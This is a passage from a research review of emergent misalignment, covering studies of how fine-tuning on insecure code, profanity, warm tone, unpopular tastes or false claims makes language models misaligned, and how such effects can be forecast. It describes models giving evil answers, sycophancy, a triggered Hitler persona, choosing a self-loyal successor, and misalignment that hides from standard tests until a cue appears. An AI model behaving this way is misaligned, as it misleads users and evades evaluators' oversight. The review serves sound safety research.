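Because quite different vectors can produce the same trait, Li and colleagues also tested the directions by ablation, which removes a direction from the activations:

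*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *v* is the misalignment direction, scaled to length 1. They applied this to the version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice.

| Direction removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled the misalignment rate. The near-zero similarity between the two directions explains why removing one did not correct the misalignment associated with the other, but not why it made the model worse. The experiment had no control in which a random direction was removed, so the increase might come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to insecure code. The result also comes from a single pair of datasets in one model.

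Both sides may be right about their own data. Misalignment directions seem to converge among datasets that share a form and diverge when the form changes. If so, a developer who monitors only one direction may miss some kinds of misalignment. But this pattern doesn't show that register causes the divergence, because code also differs from advice in task and data format.

### Adding only profanity

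A forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, describes an attempt to change only the tone of the fine-tuning data. The researcher had Llama-3.1-8B explain the topics of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. A second model, instructed to keep the answers accurate and helpful, added frequent swearing. Two models then rejected any answers that insulted the reader, added speculation or disparaged people. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the roughly 2,000 remaining examples and, as a control, another copy on the original answers.

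Measuring the effect was difficult because the judge model marked answers down for profanity. An enthusiastic, profane description of the Svalbard seed vault, written for a bored user, scored only 10 out of 100 for alignment. The researcher switched to a different judge and told it to ignore the language and rate only the substance, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The judge may have learned the same association between swearing and bad character that the experiment was meant to detect.

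The researcher therefore read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst, and considered ten of them clearly malicious and two selfish. The control model gave no malicious answers. The researcher's relatives spot-checked ten of these decisions, which is a weak check, but the result is clear enough to conclude that the automatic scores greatly exaggerated the harm.

The profane model also seemed less malicious than the insecure-code model. It insulted a bored user and then offered to help. As ruler of the world, it proposed a global minimum wage and a ban on most fossil fuels. When offered a wish, it gave one sinister answer, requesting help to track down a woman who had left, but in another it requested an FBI file about The Doors. The researcher concluded that all of these answers were consistent with the sort of person who swears a lot.

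This fits Agha's theory of register, but the researcher drew the conclusion after reading the answers, and many kinds of rude, selfish or eccentric answer could fit a person who swears. The experiment also doesn't establish how the change happened. The researcher suggests the swear words themselves might make bad continuations more likely, and proposes to test this by having the original model continue from the first swear word in the profane model's answers.

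In a follow-up post, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, the same researcher reports that the directions from several misaligned models form distinct clusters. Most datasets had only one training run, and a commenter warned that results can vary considerably between runs. The researcher replied that two medical models, trained by different groups, gave nearly identical directions.

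### Warmth and agreement

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a much larger test of tone. The researchers took real conversations with chatbots and had the answers rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The new answers used more expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on these answers.

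On questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' factual error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

The experiment is unusually well controlled. Three of the models also had a "cold" version, fine-tuned on the same conversations but with direct, concise and neutral answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning on a new tone does not by itself make a model less accurate. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 6.99 points. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge, and all five did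 on mathematics.

The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so this was not emergent misalignment in the usual sense. They became more agreeable and less truthful, as people sometimes do when they want to be kind, while the profane model became rude. In both cases, the side effects fit the kind of speaker that the new tone suggests.

Several of the warm features, including first-person pronouns, would raise a text's score on Biber's first dimension, so register could explain this result. But validation is a matter of stance, because telling people that their feelings make sense means taking their side. Nobody has tried making the answers more conversational without also making them more supportive, so it isn't clear whether the pronouns or the support led to the sycophancy.

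### Bad taste and excrement

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on open questions about music, architecture and other matters of taste, each answered with an unpopular preference. These are the preferences that Li and colleagues later recast as code. None of the answers harmed or disobeyed the user, but the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the standard test questions.

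A control dataset of popular preferences, stated in the same contexts and just as forcefully, produced notably less misalignment than unpopular preferences did. Woodruff also tried longer answers that explained the preference, and varied how strongly the model expressed it. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the model stated them mildly and at length. The results were similar in Qwen2.5-32B.

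This is hard to explain with the strong version of the register account. A sentence praising recorder solos has much the same grammar as one praising string quartets, and the task and data format are identical. As with the insecure code, counting pronouns and verb forms would not have shown which dataset was dangerous.

Stance might explain the difference. One forum commenter suggested that the model treats the unpopular tastes as provocation, and proposed having it confess to them with embarrassment instead. If the misalignment then disappeared, that would suggest the provocation had caused it rather than the tastes themselves. Another commenter asked whether the model had become evil or merely contrarian, and suggested testing it on opinions that are unpopular but ethical.

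*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) took the idea further by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano on 200 harmless, correct answers that all involved excrement. For example, the answer to a question about what one might find on a pavement was "Dog poo", and a new cat owner's shopping list included a litter box. Some of the resulting model's answers expressed a wish to hack into government systems or encouraged users to mix cleaning products. Such answers were rare, but more frequent than in the original model or in a control trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, commented that harmless fine-tuning can itself produce misalignment rates of 1–2% on these tests.

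The experiment is weak evidence about register, because most of the answers use ordinary language and only their subject is odd. It is a better test of whether surprising training data alone can make a model misaligned. Training loss measures this surprise, and it started at about 6 nats for the scatological answers and 3 for the ordinary ones. At the start, the model therefore gave each correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 400 in the scatological answers and 1 in 20 in the ordinary ones. Both runs ended at about 1 nat, so the scatological data had changed the model more.

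Surprise doesn't seem to be enough. A commenter rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, in which the excrement on the pavement and the person walking past are the same awareness. These answers were even more surprising, with a starting loss of about 7 nats, but they caused less misalignment. This was one informal run on a small model, but it suggests that it matters what kind of person would give the odd answers.

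Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site, using either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answer to each question. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, although the low-rated answers caused more. One interpretation is that even good answers weaken the Assistant persona if they read like forum posts rather than an assistant's replies. Testing this would have required rewriting the high-rated answers in the Assistant's usual prose.

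### Answer length

Length, a simpler property than register, can distort these comparisons. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues studied whether models can switch repeatedly between misalignment and alignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again.

The model's apparent quick recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. Before that, the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 of these longer examples were enough to bring the misalignment rate down sharply, and the model then stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice. With matched lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

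The study doesn't explain why longer answers had this effect. Its main experiments used one model and one subject, although medical advice showed similar trends. The result is still a reason to recheck other quick recoveries, including Wang and colleagues' realignment of the insecure-code model. Li and colleagues' reformatting deserves the same check, because a piece of advice and a function that encodes it probably differ in length.

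Misalignment also depends on how thoroughly a model learns the data. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. If code is easier or harder to learn than prose, the code and prose versions of a dataset could cause different amounts of misalignment even if their form had no other effect.

### Task matters more than subject

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on the effect of task in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They built 12 harmful datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). In a medical advice example, a user who feels well on an antidepressant asks about stopping it, and the Assistant replies that they can simply stop. In a financial summary, the Assistant turns a warning against holding too much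 of an employer's stock into a recommendation to do so.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset and tested it on all 12 combinations. Misalignment was usually strongest on the task from the training data, and changing the subject made relatively little difference. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring was more misaligned than one trained on harmful critiques when both tutored on other subjects. Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B all showed this pattern.

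Some prompts leave more room for harm than others. It is easier to give dangerous advice about a failing marriage than to write a dangerous summary of a passage about mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a model rate how much room each prompt left, and misalignment rates were higher on prompts that left more. In a second test set, which covered 29 subjects, they balanced these ratings across the four tasks. Misalignment rates still tended to be highest when training and testing used the same task.

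The apparent effect of task could be an effect of register. Misalignment spread readily between advice and tutoring, and Askin and colleagues suggest that this is because both can tell the user directly what to do. Such text also uses "you", "should" and "must" often, whereas a summary of a financial document rarely does. The researchers did not measure these features, so either the shared grammar or the shared task could explain the spread.

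An artificial version of the experiment suggests that a shared task can be enough for misalignment to spread. Askin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sequences of meaningless symbols. The subject determined which groups of symbols could follow one another, and the task determined which part of the sequence the model had to reproduce. In one task, the "aligned" answer was the last group and the "misaligned" answer was the first. They then trained a model to give misaligned answers for one subject and one task. On that task, misaligned answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five subjects, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training subject. On other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points and was largest when the rule for choosing the answer was similar to that of the trained task.

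These symbols have no situation of use, so they have no register in the linguists' sense. But each task began with its own label and ended with its own closing symbols, much as a letter has a greeting and a sign-off. The models may have relied partly on these markers.

Zhang and colleagues looked only at activations on the prompts, so their results also suggest that the form of the request matters. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted both. Studies of register in training data usually focus on the answers and would miss this effect.

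The same text can produce very different rates of misalignment when a model learns from another model's predictions. Askin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in a fixed set of answers. The student's misalignment rate averaged 52.8% over four combinations of subject and task when the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, but 12.8% when it was misaligned on sports summaries. Register can't explain this difference, because the text was the same in both cases. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use a teacher's probabilities, but developers who train one model on another's predictions can't judge the risk from the text alone.

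## Can the effect of a data shift be predicted in advance?

Before training on a new dataset, a developer would like to know whether it will make the model misaligned, how badly, and on which prompts. Researchers have tried several forecasting methods, but none predicts all three.

| Method | What it needs | Whether misalignment will occur | How strong it will be | Which prompts will show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
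| A language model reads the data and rates it | The data, plus results from other fine-tuned models | Fairly well | Not tested | Only which kind of misbehaviour |
| Projection of the data onto persona vectors | The data and the model before fine-tuning | Partly | Unreliable | No |
| Distance from a prompt to the training prompts | The prompts and the model before fine-tuning | No | No | Well, for groups of prompts |
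| A direction fitted to misalignment scores | A model that is already fine-tuned | No | No | Moderately well, for reworded prompts |

### Asking a model to read the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will make one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

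The researchers scored forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a case in which the misbehaviour increased gets a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that read 100 training examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast how training would affect their own behaviour scored 0.448.

A more structured system reached 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen. One model samples the dataset and writes a report on anything corrupting in it. A second model reads the report and rates how coherent and deliberate the data's push toward each kind of misbehaviour looks. A simple regression combines these ratings with two base rates. It relies almost entirely on the highest of the 16 ratings, which suggests that one strong bad tendency in the data helps predict the others.

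The benchmark measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model writes freely. When the researchers used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real chat dataset, models trained on the remaining data did better on the benchmark, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

The data may also matter less than this result implies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and more severe misalignment in larger models. Stopping training early usually prevented it, because the models learned the intended task first. In *Alignment Forecasting*, by contrast, the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model. The two studies measured misalignment differently, but a forecast that ignores the model and the length of training is clearly incomplete.

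Even a correct forecast of the misalignment rate would be incomplete, because fine-tuned models with the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions can misbehave in different ways (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

### Projecting the data onto persona vectors

The researchers who introduced persona vectors in 2025 also proposed using them to screen data. Before any fine-tuning, the model reads the dataset, and the researchers project its activations onto the vector for a trait such as "evil". *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found that a model's shift along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with the trait it later showed.

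Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the screening method on data that is false but harmless. They compared each false dataset with a true one written in the same way:

screening score = (average projection of the false data) − (average projection of the true data)

Subtracting the true data should cancel out the subject and the way of writing, leaving the effect of the falsehood.

In the first experiment, Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the misalignment rate rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In every subject, the data's projections onto the persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with wrongness. This suggests that the vectors would have ranked the datasets within each subject fairly well.

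The second experiment compared pairs of datasets that asserted the same false outcome, one pair for each of 12 recent events. The researchers generated the first dataset in each pair by instructing a model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a coherent account of a world in which the outcome was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning, leaving only the questions and answers. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but the two had similar projections on the vectors for all eight traits tested, including evil. The projections therefore reflected the falsehood but did not predict how much misalignment it would cause.

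Misalignment did correlate with whether the fine-tuned model's activations still marked the true outcome as true. The correlation was 0.96 across the events in the first type of dataset, with one outlier about Pluto excluded. The most misaligned models were those that produced statements their own activations still marked as false. However, this can be measured only after training. In the first experiment, the original model's disbelief in the wrong answers was also a good predictor (correlations above 0.8 within each subject), and a developer could measure that before training. But each subject had only five levels of wrongness, and high correlations are easier to get with so few points.

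Another method uses the data's activations to imitate training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations at the last token of each training example and added the result to the same model's activations while it answered test questions:

*h* ← *h* + *α* · *m*

Here *m* is the average and *α* sets the strength. One dataset contained no visible mention of pandas but was designed to make models prefer them. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on it raised the rate at which the model named the panda as its favourite animal from 13.4% to 30%, and the method forecast 25.8%. For a similar dataset about Ronald Reagan, the method forecast 22%, but the true figure was 98.4%. The researchers chose the best result from a range of strengths, which makes the method look more accurate than it is.

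The method forecast almost the same rate of unsafe answers for secure code (45.05%) as for insecure code (44.85%). The fine-tuned models' actual rates were also close, and slightly higher for secure code (47.85%) than for insecure code (45.40%). The experiment therefore did not produce the difference that a forecast of emergent misalignment would need to detect.

### Features that lie close together

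Why would training on one bad habit strengthen another? One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so a change along one direction also moves the activations along its neighbours. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two directions of length 1, then:

change along *d*₂ = (change along *d*₁) × (*d*₁ · *d*₂)

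Suppose the direction for careless medical advice has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the one for toxicity. If fine-tuning pushes the activations 10 units along the first, they also move 3 units along the second.

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) developed this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study measured how similar the training data, including the answers, was to a harmful direction, and confirmed that the shared geometry pushes a model's writing toward harm. A dataset's closeness to toxic features could therefore help forecast whether it will cause misalignment. It is less useful for predicting which prompts will reveal the misalignment, and the forecast depends on which toxic features the researchers choose.

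Superposition could also make register matter. If the direction for swearing happened to lie near one for cruelty, training on friendly profanity would make a model somewhat crueller, even though none of the answers were cruel. Measuring the angle between the two directions would be a simple test of this.

### Which prompts will show it

Li and colleagues predict where misalignment will appear from the prompts alone. They average the original model's activations at the last token of every training prompt to find the centre of the training data, *μ*. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the distance is one minus the cosine similarity:

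distance = 1 − (*a* · *μ*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*μ*‖)

They tested this on 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, using 822 real chat messages that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for evil. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, put them into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's average score with its distance. The average rank correlation was −0.73, so groups closer to the training data got more evil answers. In the original models it was only −0.07, so the pattern wasn't just due to the closest prompts being more likely to get an evil answer from any model.

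For a single prompt, the prediction would be much less accurate than −0.73 suggests, because averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the differences between individual answers. The figure is also for the layer that worked best for each model. Zhang and colleagues tested prediction on individual prompts. They projected each prompt's activations from before fine-tuning onto 150 random directions, then used a regression on these projections to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning. The regression explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores on held-out prompts.

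The distance may also partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for evil answers, tended to be closer to the training data. But distance also predicted misalignment in the insecure-code dataset, which did not show this pattern.

A more basic limitation is that the main version of the distance uses only prompts, so a dataset of good medical advice would have the same centre as a dataset of bad answers to the same questions. A developer can use the distance to estimate where behaviour might change, but not whether the change will be harmful.

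### Small changes in wording

Li and colleagues also added random tokens to the end of Betley and colleagues' eight questions. These tokens hardly change a question's meaning, yet they changed the average evil score, with a spread of 52 to 74 points depending on the model. Distance barely predicted these changes. A persona or register account also doesn't explain why a meaningless token should matter so much.

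The researchers therefore fitted a new direction *v* to the answers of the misaligned model. For each of the 822 chat messages, let *x* be the original model's average activation over its answer and *y* the misaligned model's evil score. The fit chooses the *v* that minimises:

average of [(*x* − *μ*) · *v* − *y*]² + *λ*‖*v*‖²

Here, *μ* is the centre of the training data, this time computed from answers. The last term penalises long vectors to limit overfitting to the 822 examples. The prediction for a new wording is (*x* − *μ*) · *v*.

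Across three models, the correlation between the predictions and the evil scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 for random tokens and from 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. For the convergent misalignment direction from earlier work, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. The fitted direction is more reliable, but fitting it requires scores from a model that has already become misaligned, so it can't be used to predict misalignment before training. It could help a developer find wordings that expose a known problem.

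### Models that pass the standard tests

If misalignment appears mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, a test made of ordinary questions could miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that this happens with several methods developers use to prevent emergent misalignment.

One method is to dilute the bad data with good data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. They also tested it with a system prompt that asked for each answer as a Python string inside a code template. With this prompt, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the training data was insecure code. The misaligned answers were broadly harmful, as in ordinary emergent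 misalignment, and not just bad code.

Training on good data afterwards worked better. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. This was about ten times the rate without the prompt, but still very low.

The study also showed that one of Betley and colleagues' control datasets, which had seemed harmless, can cause misalignment. In this dataset, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as a class. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the test questions as class material, GPT-4.1 models trained on the dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. The stated purpose had therefore confined the misalignment to similar requests without preventing it altogether. The effect was negligible in GPT-4o.

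Results like these would follow from a register account. If a model has learned how language varies with the situation, it can reduce its errors on mixed training data by treating code requests and chat as separate situations. Reducing those errors then doesn't require changing how it answers in chat, where the training examples are harmless. The model identifies the situation from features that recur throughout the harmful examples, such as code templates.

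Commercial models already respond to such cues in harmless ways. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a list of everyday suggestions, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, and the model turned the list into a computer program. They attribute such errors to post-training data that comes in separate batches, each with its own formatting and phrasing. They traced many errors in the open model Tülu 3 to particular patterns in the data.

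The cue can also be a topic rather than a register. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and the other dishes, 80% of the data, were safe. The register and genre were nearly the same throughout. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It seems that a model can use any feature that separates the harmful examples from the rest as a cue.

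Another experiment shows that the cue can be superficial. Developers sometimes add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to produce it by default. The researchers did this with a dataset that makes models identify as Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterwards, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the Hitler persona back, although it means the opposite of the training instruction. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different training instruction did not have this side effect.

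### Is there an evil persona?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. If it were, they reason, a misaligned model should behave like an ordinary model told to be evil. They tested this with four models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code, and separately gave the unchanged models either an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers. The table shows how the evil scores correlated with distance from the training data, this time on 2,000 unfiltered chat messages.

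| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average evil score (0–100) | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

All four fine-tuned models gave more evil answers near the training data, but the prompted models showed no consistent pattern. This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning turns on the same evil character everywhere. Olmo is an exception, since prompting it to be evil produced nearly the same correlation as fine-tuning.

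A persona theorist can reply that few people hold the view Li and colleagues refute. Marks and colleagues' theory already allows the Assistant to vary with context. The prompted models had never been trained on the insecure code, so there was no reason for their behaviour to depend on how closely a prompt resembled that code. A system prompt applies to the whole conversation, while each training example is evidence about how the Assistant behaves in a particular kind of conversation. On this view, fine-tuning changes P(persona | context) most in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar when they say models learn "conditional personas". Their coding prompt brought out harmful advice and extreme views on many subjects, as one would expect if it had brought out a character.

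The two sides may also disagree partly because they studied different training methods. Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters, for their 12 main models, whereas many other studies use low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model along a persona direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not.

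However, if the persona can change with every context, as the reply suggests, almost any pattern of misbehaviour is compatible with the theory. To make predictions, persona theorists need to specify in advance which contexts will bring out which character.

A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to portray people with any subtlety, rather than giving it a new character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to play various personas and answer on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. But training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so much of the change did not come from harmful data.

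### A predictor based only on register

The strong version of the proposal implies that a developer could forecast misalignment by counting grammatical features. A simple predictor would compare the training answers with the Assistant's usual prose. Let *D*₁ to *D*₆ be the average scores of the training answers on Biber's six dimensions, and *A*₁ to *A*₆ the average scores of the model's ordinary answers. If all the scores are standardised, the size of the shift is:

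*R* = √[(*D*₁ − *A*₁)² + … + (*D*₆ − *A*₆)²]

The predictor forecasts more misalignment when *R* is larger. The next table applies it to four kinds of data whose effects researchers have already measured. The shift sizes are estimates based on how the data was made.

| Training data | Likely shift in register | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice in ordinary Assistant prose | Small | Little misalignment | 17–35% misaligned answers |
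| Good advice in the same prose | Small | Little misalignment | At most 0.4% |
| Profane but helpful answers | Large | Much misalignment | Mostly rudeness, with a few malicious answers |
| Human-written web pages that activate villain features | Large | Much misalignment | At most 4.6%, with many incoherent answers |

The predictor is correct only for the good advice. It fails to flag the harmful advice, which is the most dangerous of the four datasets, and overestimates the danger of the profanity. The result for the web pages is less certain because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned.

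Any formula that uses only *D*₁ to *D*₆ must give the same forecast for two datasets with the same scores. If good and bad advice have nearly the same scores, no such formula can reliably tell them apart, even if it gives some dimensions more weight or measures the shift toward registers in which villains often speak.

In practice the scores may differ a little, because careful advice often includes hedges and conditions, such as "usually" or "if the pain gets worse", that reckless advice may leave out. A register score could then identify bad advice by its confident wording, but it would fail on reckless advice with plenty of hedges.

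*Knowingly Wrong* comes close to testing the point directly. For the trivia data, the researchers asked for both the true and the false answers as one short, plain sentence without hedging. One false answer was "You would go to Madrid to see the Eiffel Tower". Replacing "Madrid" with "Paris" makes it true without changing the grammar. In the experiment on recent events, each true dataset differed from its false counterpart only in the claim. Only the false versions raised the rate of misaligned answers, a difference that register can't explain.

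None of these forecasting studies reports Biber scores for its training data, so it is unclear how well register would predict the effects of a wider range of datasets. The 32 datasets in *Alignment Forecasting* would make a good test. Researchers could compute the six Biber scores for each dataset, fit a regression on some of the datasets, and see how close its AUROC on the rest comes to 0.801. They would have to check that the scores didn't merely reflect how each dataset was made, since *Alignment Forecasting* generated its harmful and harmless examples by different procedures.

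### Adding stance

An obvious repair is to add the stance of the training answers. Suppose a judge rates how harmful the stance is from 0 to 1, and another measure gives the closeness of the register to the Assistant's usual prose, also from 0 to 1. The forecast could be:

risk = (harmfulness of stance) × (closeness to the Assistant's register)

Harmful advice in Assistant prose might score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and good advice in the same prose 0 × 0.9 = 0. A villain's monologue might score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and profane but helpful answers 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These invented numbers fit all four cases in the table, as expected, because the formula was designed with those cases in mind. A fifth case is harder to explain. Li and colleagues' insecure code caused less misalignment when it was rewritten as advice, even though advice is closer to the Assistant's usual prose. The formula can explain this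 only if the rewriting also softened the stance.

The repair replaces the strong version of the proposal with a weaker one, because stance now determines whether the data is dangerous. Register affects only how readily a model applies the lesson to the Assistant and in which situations, and even this needs evidence. Researchers could test whether register improves forecasts of new datasets' effects by comparing forecasts from stance alone with forecasts from stance and register together. The structured system in *Alignment Forecasting* is already close to a stance-only predictor, since it rates how deliberate the corruption looks and doesn't count any grammatical features.

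Judging stance from the text also has limits. On the false datasets about recent events, the safety filter Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of examples, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. A false claim about a recent event doesn't sound hostile, and whether it is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the speaker believes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' evidence suggests that if two models trained on the same sentence, the one whose activations still marked it as false would be likely to become more misaligned.

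## Can changing the pre-training mix change the personas?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model that already has its personas. If those personas come from kinds of text, a developer could change them by changing how much of each kind the pre-training corpus contains. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that does this and then measures the personas. Some researchers have varied the registers in the corpus but measured only skill. Others have measured safety after varying the corpus's content about AI systems rather than its registers.

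### Register labels for web text

A developer who wants to change the mix first needs to know which pages belong to which register. HPLT, a collection of web text in 193 languages, includes register labels for many of those languages. According to *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), the labels come from a classifier trained on hand-labelled pages. The classifier uses nine main registers, including narrative, opinion and how-to instructions, and 25 classes in all. Many pages don't fit a single register, and 23.6% of English pages received more than one label. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) also includes register labels.

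The format labels in *Organize the Web* come from a large Llama model and two small classifiers trained to imitate its judgements. "Format" here covers a page's style, purpose and venue, so it mixes what Biber and Conrad call register, genre and style. Format is almost independent of topic. The normalised mutual information between the topic and format labels was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means each determines the other. The researchers also clustered the pages automatically, and the clusters matched the topics (0.46) much better than the formats (0.13). A developer who rebalances a corpus using automatic clusters is therefore mostly changing its topics.

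### Models trained on a single register

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used the HPLT labels to train a separate model on each register. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens of English. Results on nine standard benchmarks differed considerably between the models.

| Training register | Strong on | Weak on |
|---|---|---|
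| How-to instructions | Physical reasoning, completing a paragraph sensibly | Academic knowledge, everyday knowledge |
| Narrative | Social situations, working out what a pronoun refers to | Hard science questions |
| Informational description | Academic knowledge, science questions | Most other benchmarks |
| Song lyrics and poems | None | All nine |

None of the nine main registers did as well on its own as the unsorted collection. A mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion did best, comfortably beating the unsorted collection. Without the opinion pages, it did much worse. Adding discussion forums and transcribed speech also lowered the scores, perhaps only because this left less room for the more useful registers.

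All nine benchmarks measure skill, as do the nine in *Organize the Web*. In that paper, choosing a better mix of formats raised the average score from 51.6% to 53.4%, and choosing a better mix of topics as well raised it to 54.6%. Neither study tested whether the models became more or less safe.

That omission matters because of the result for opinion. When Vetter and colleagues ranked web pages by how strongly they activated harmful persona features, the top pages came mostly from blogs and opinion posts. A developer who chose training data by benchmark results would therefore add more opinion writing, a register in which those features are unusually active. This may be harmless, since a model can learn to represent scorn without becoming scornful. Extracting persona vectors from the single-register models would be a quick first check, if models that small can write coherently enough.

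Even then, it would be hard to tell whether register was responsible, because news and how-to pages differ in subject as well as grammar. Myntti and colleagues suggest that news helped with academic knowledge because it covers politics, business and science.

### Changing what the corpus says about AI

A model trained on many stories and articles about treacherous machines might learn that AIs behave treacherously. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining.

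The researchers trained one model on the ordinary corpus. They trained another on a version with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the pre-training data. Two more were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one set of documents the AI behaves badly, and in the other it considers behaving badly and decides against it.

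The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. They had based the synthetic documents on one set of these questions, taken from articles, and held out a second set, taken from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pre-training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
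|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

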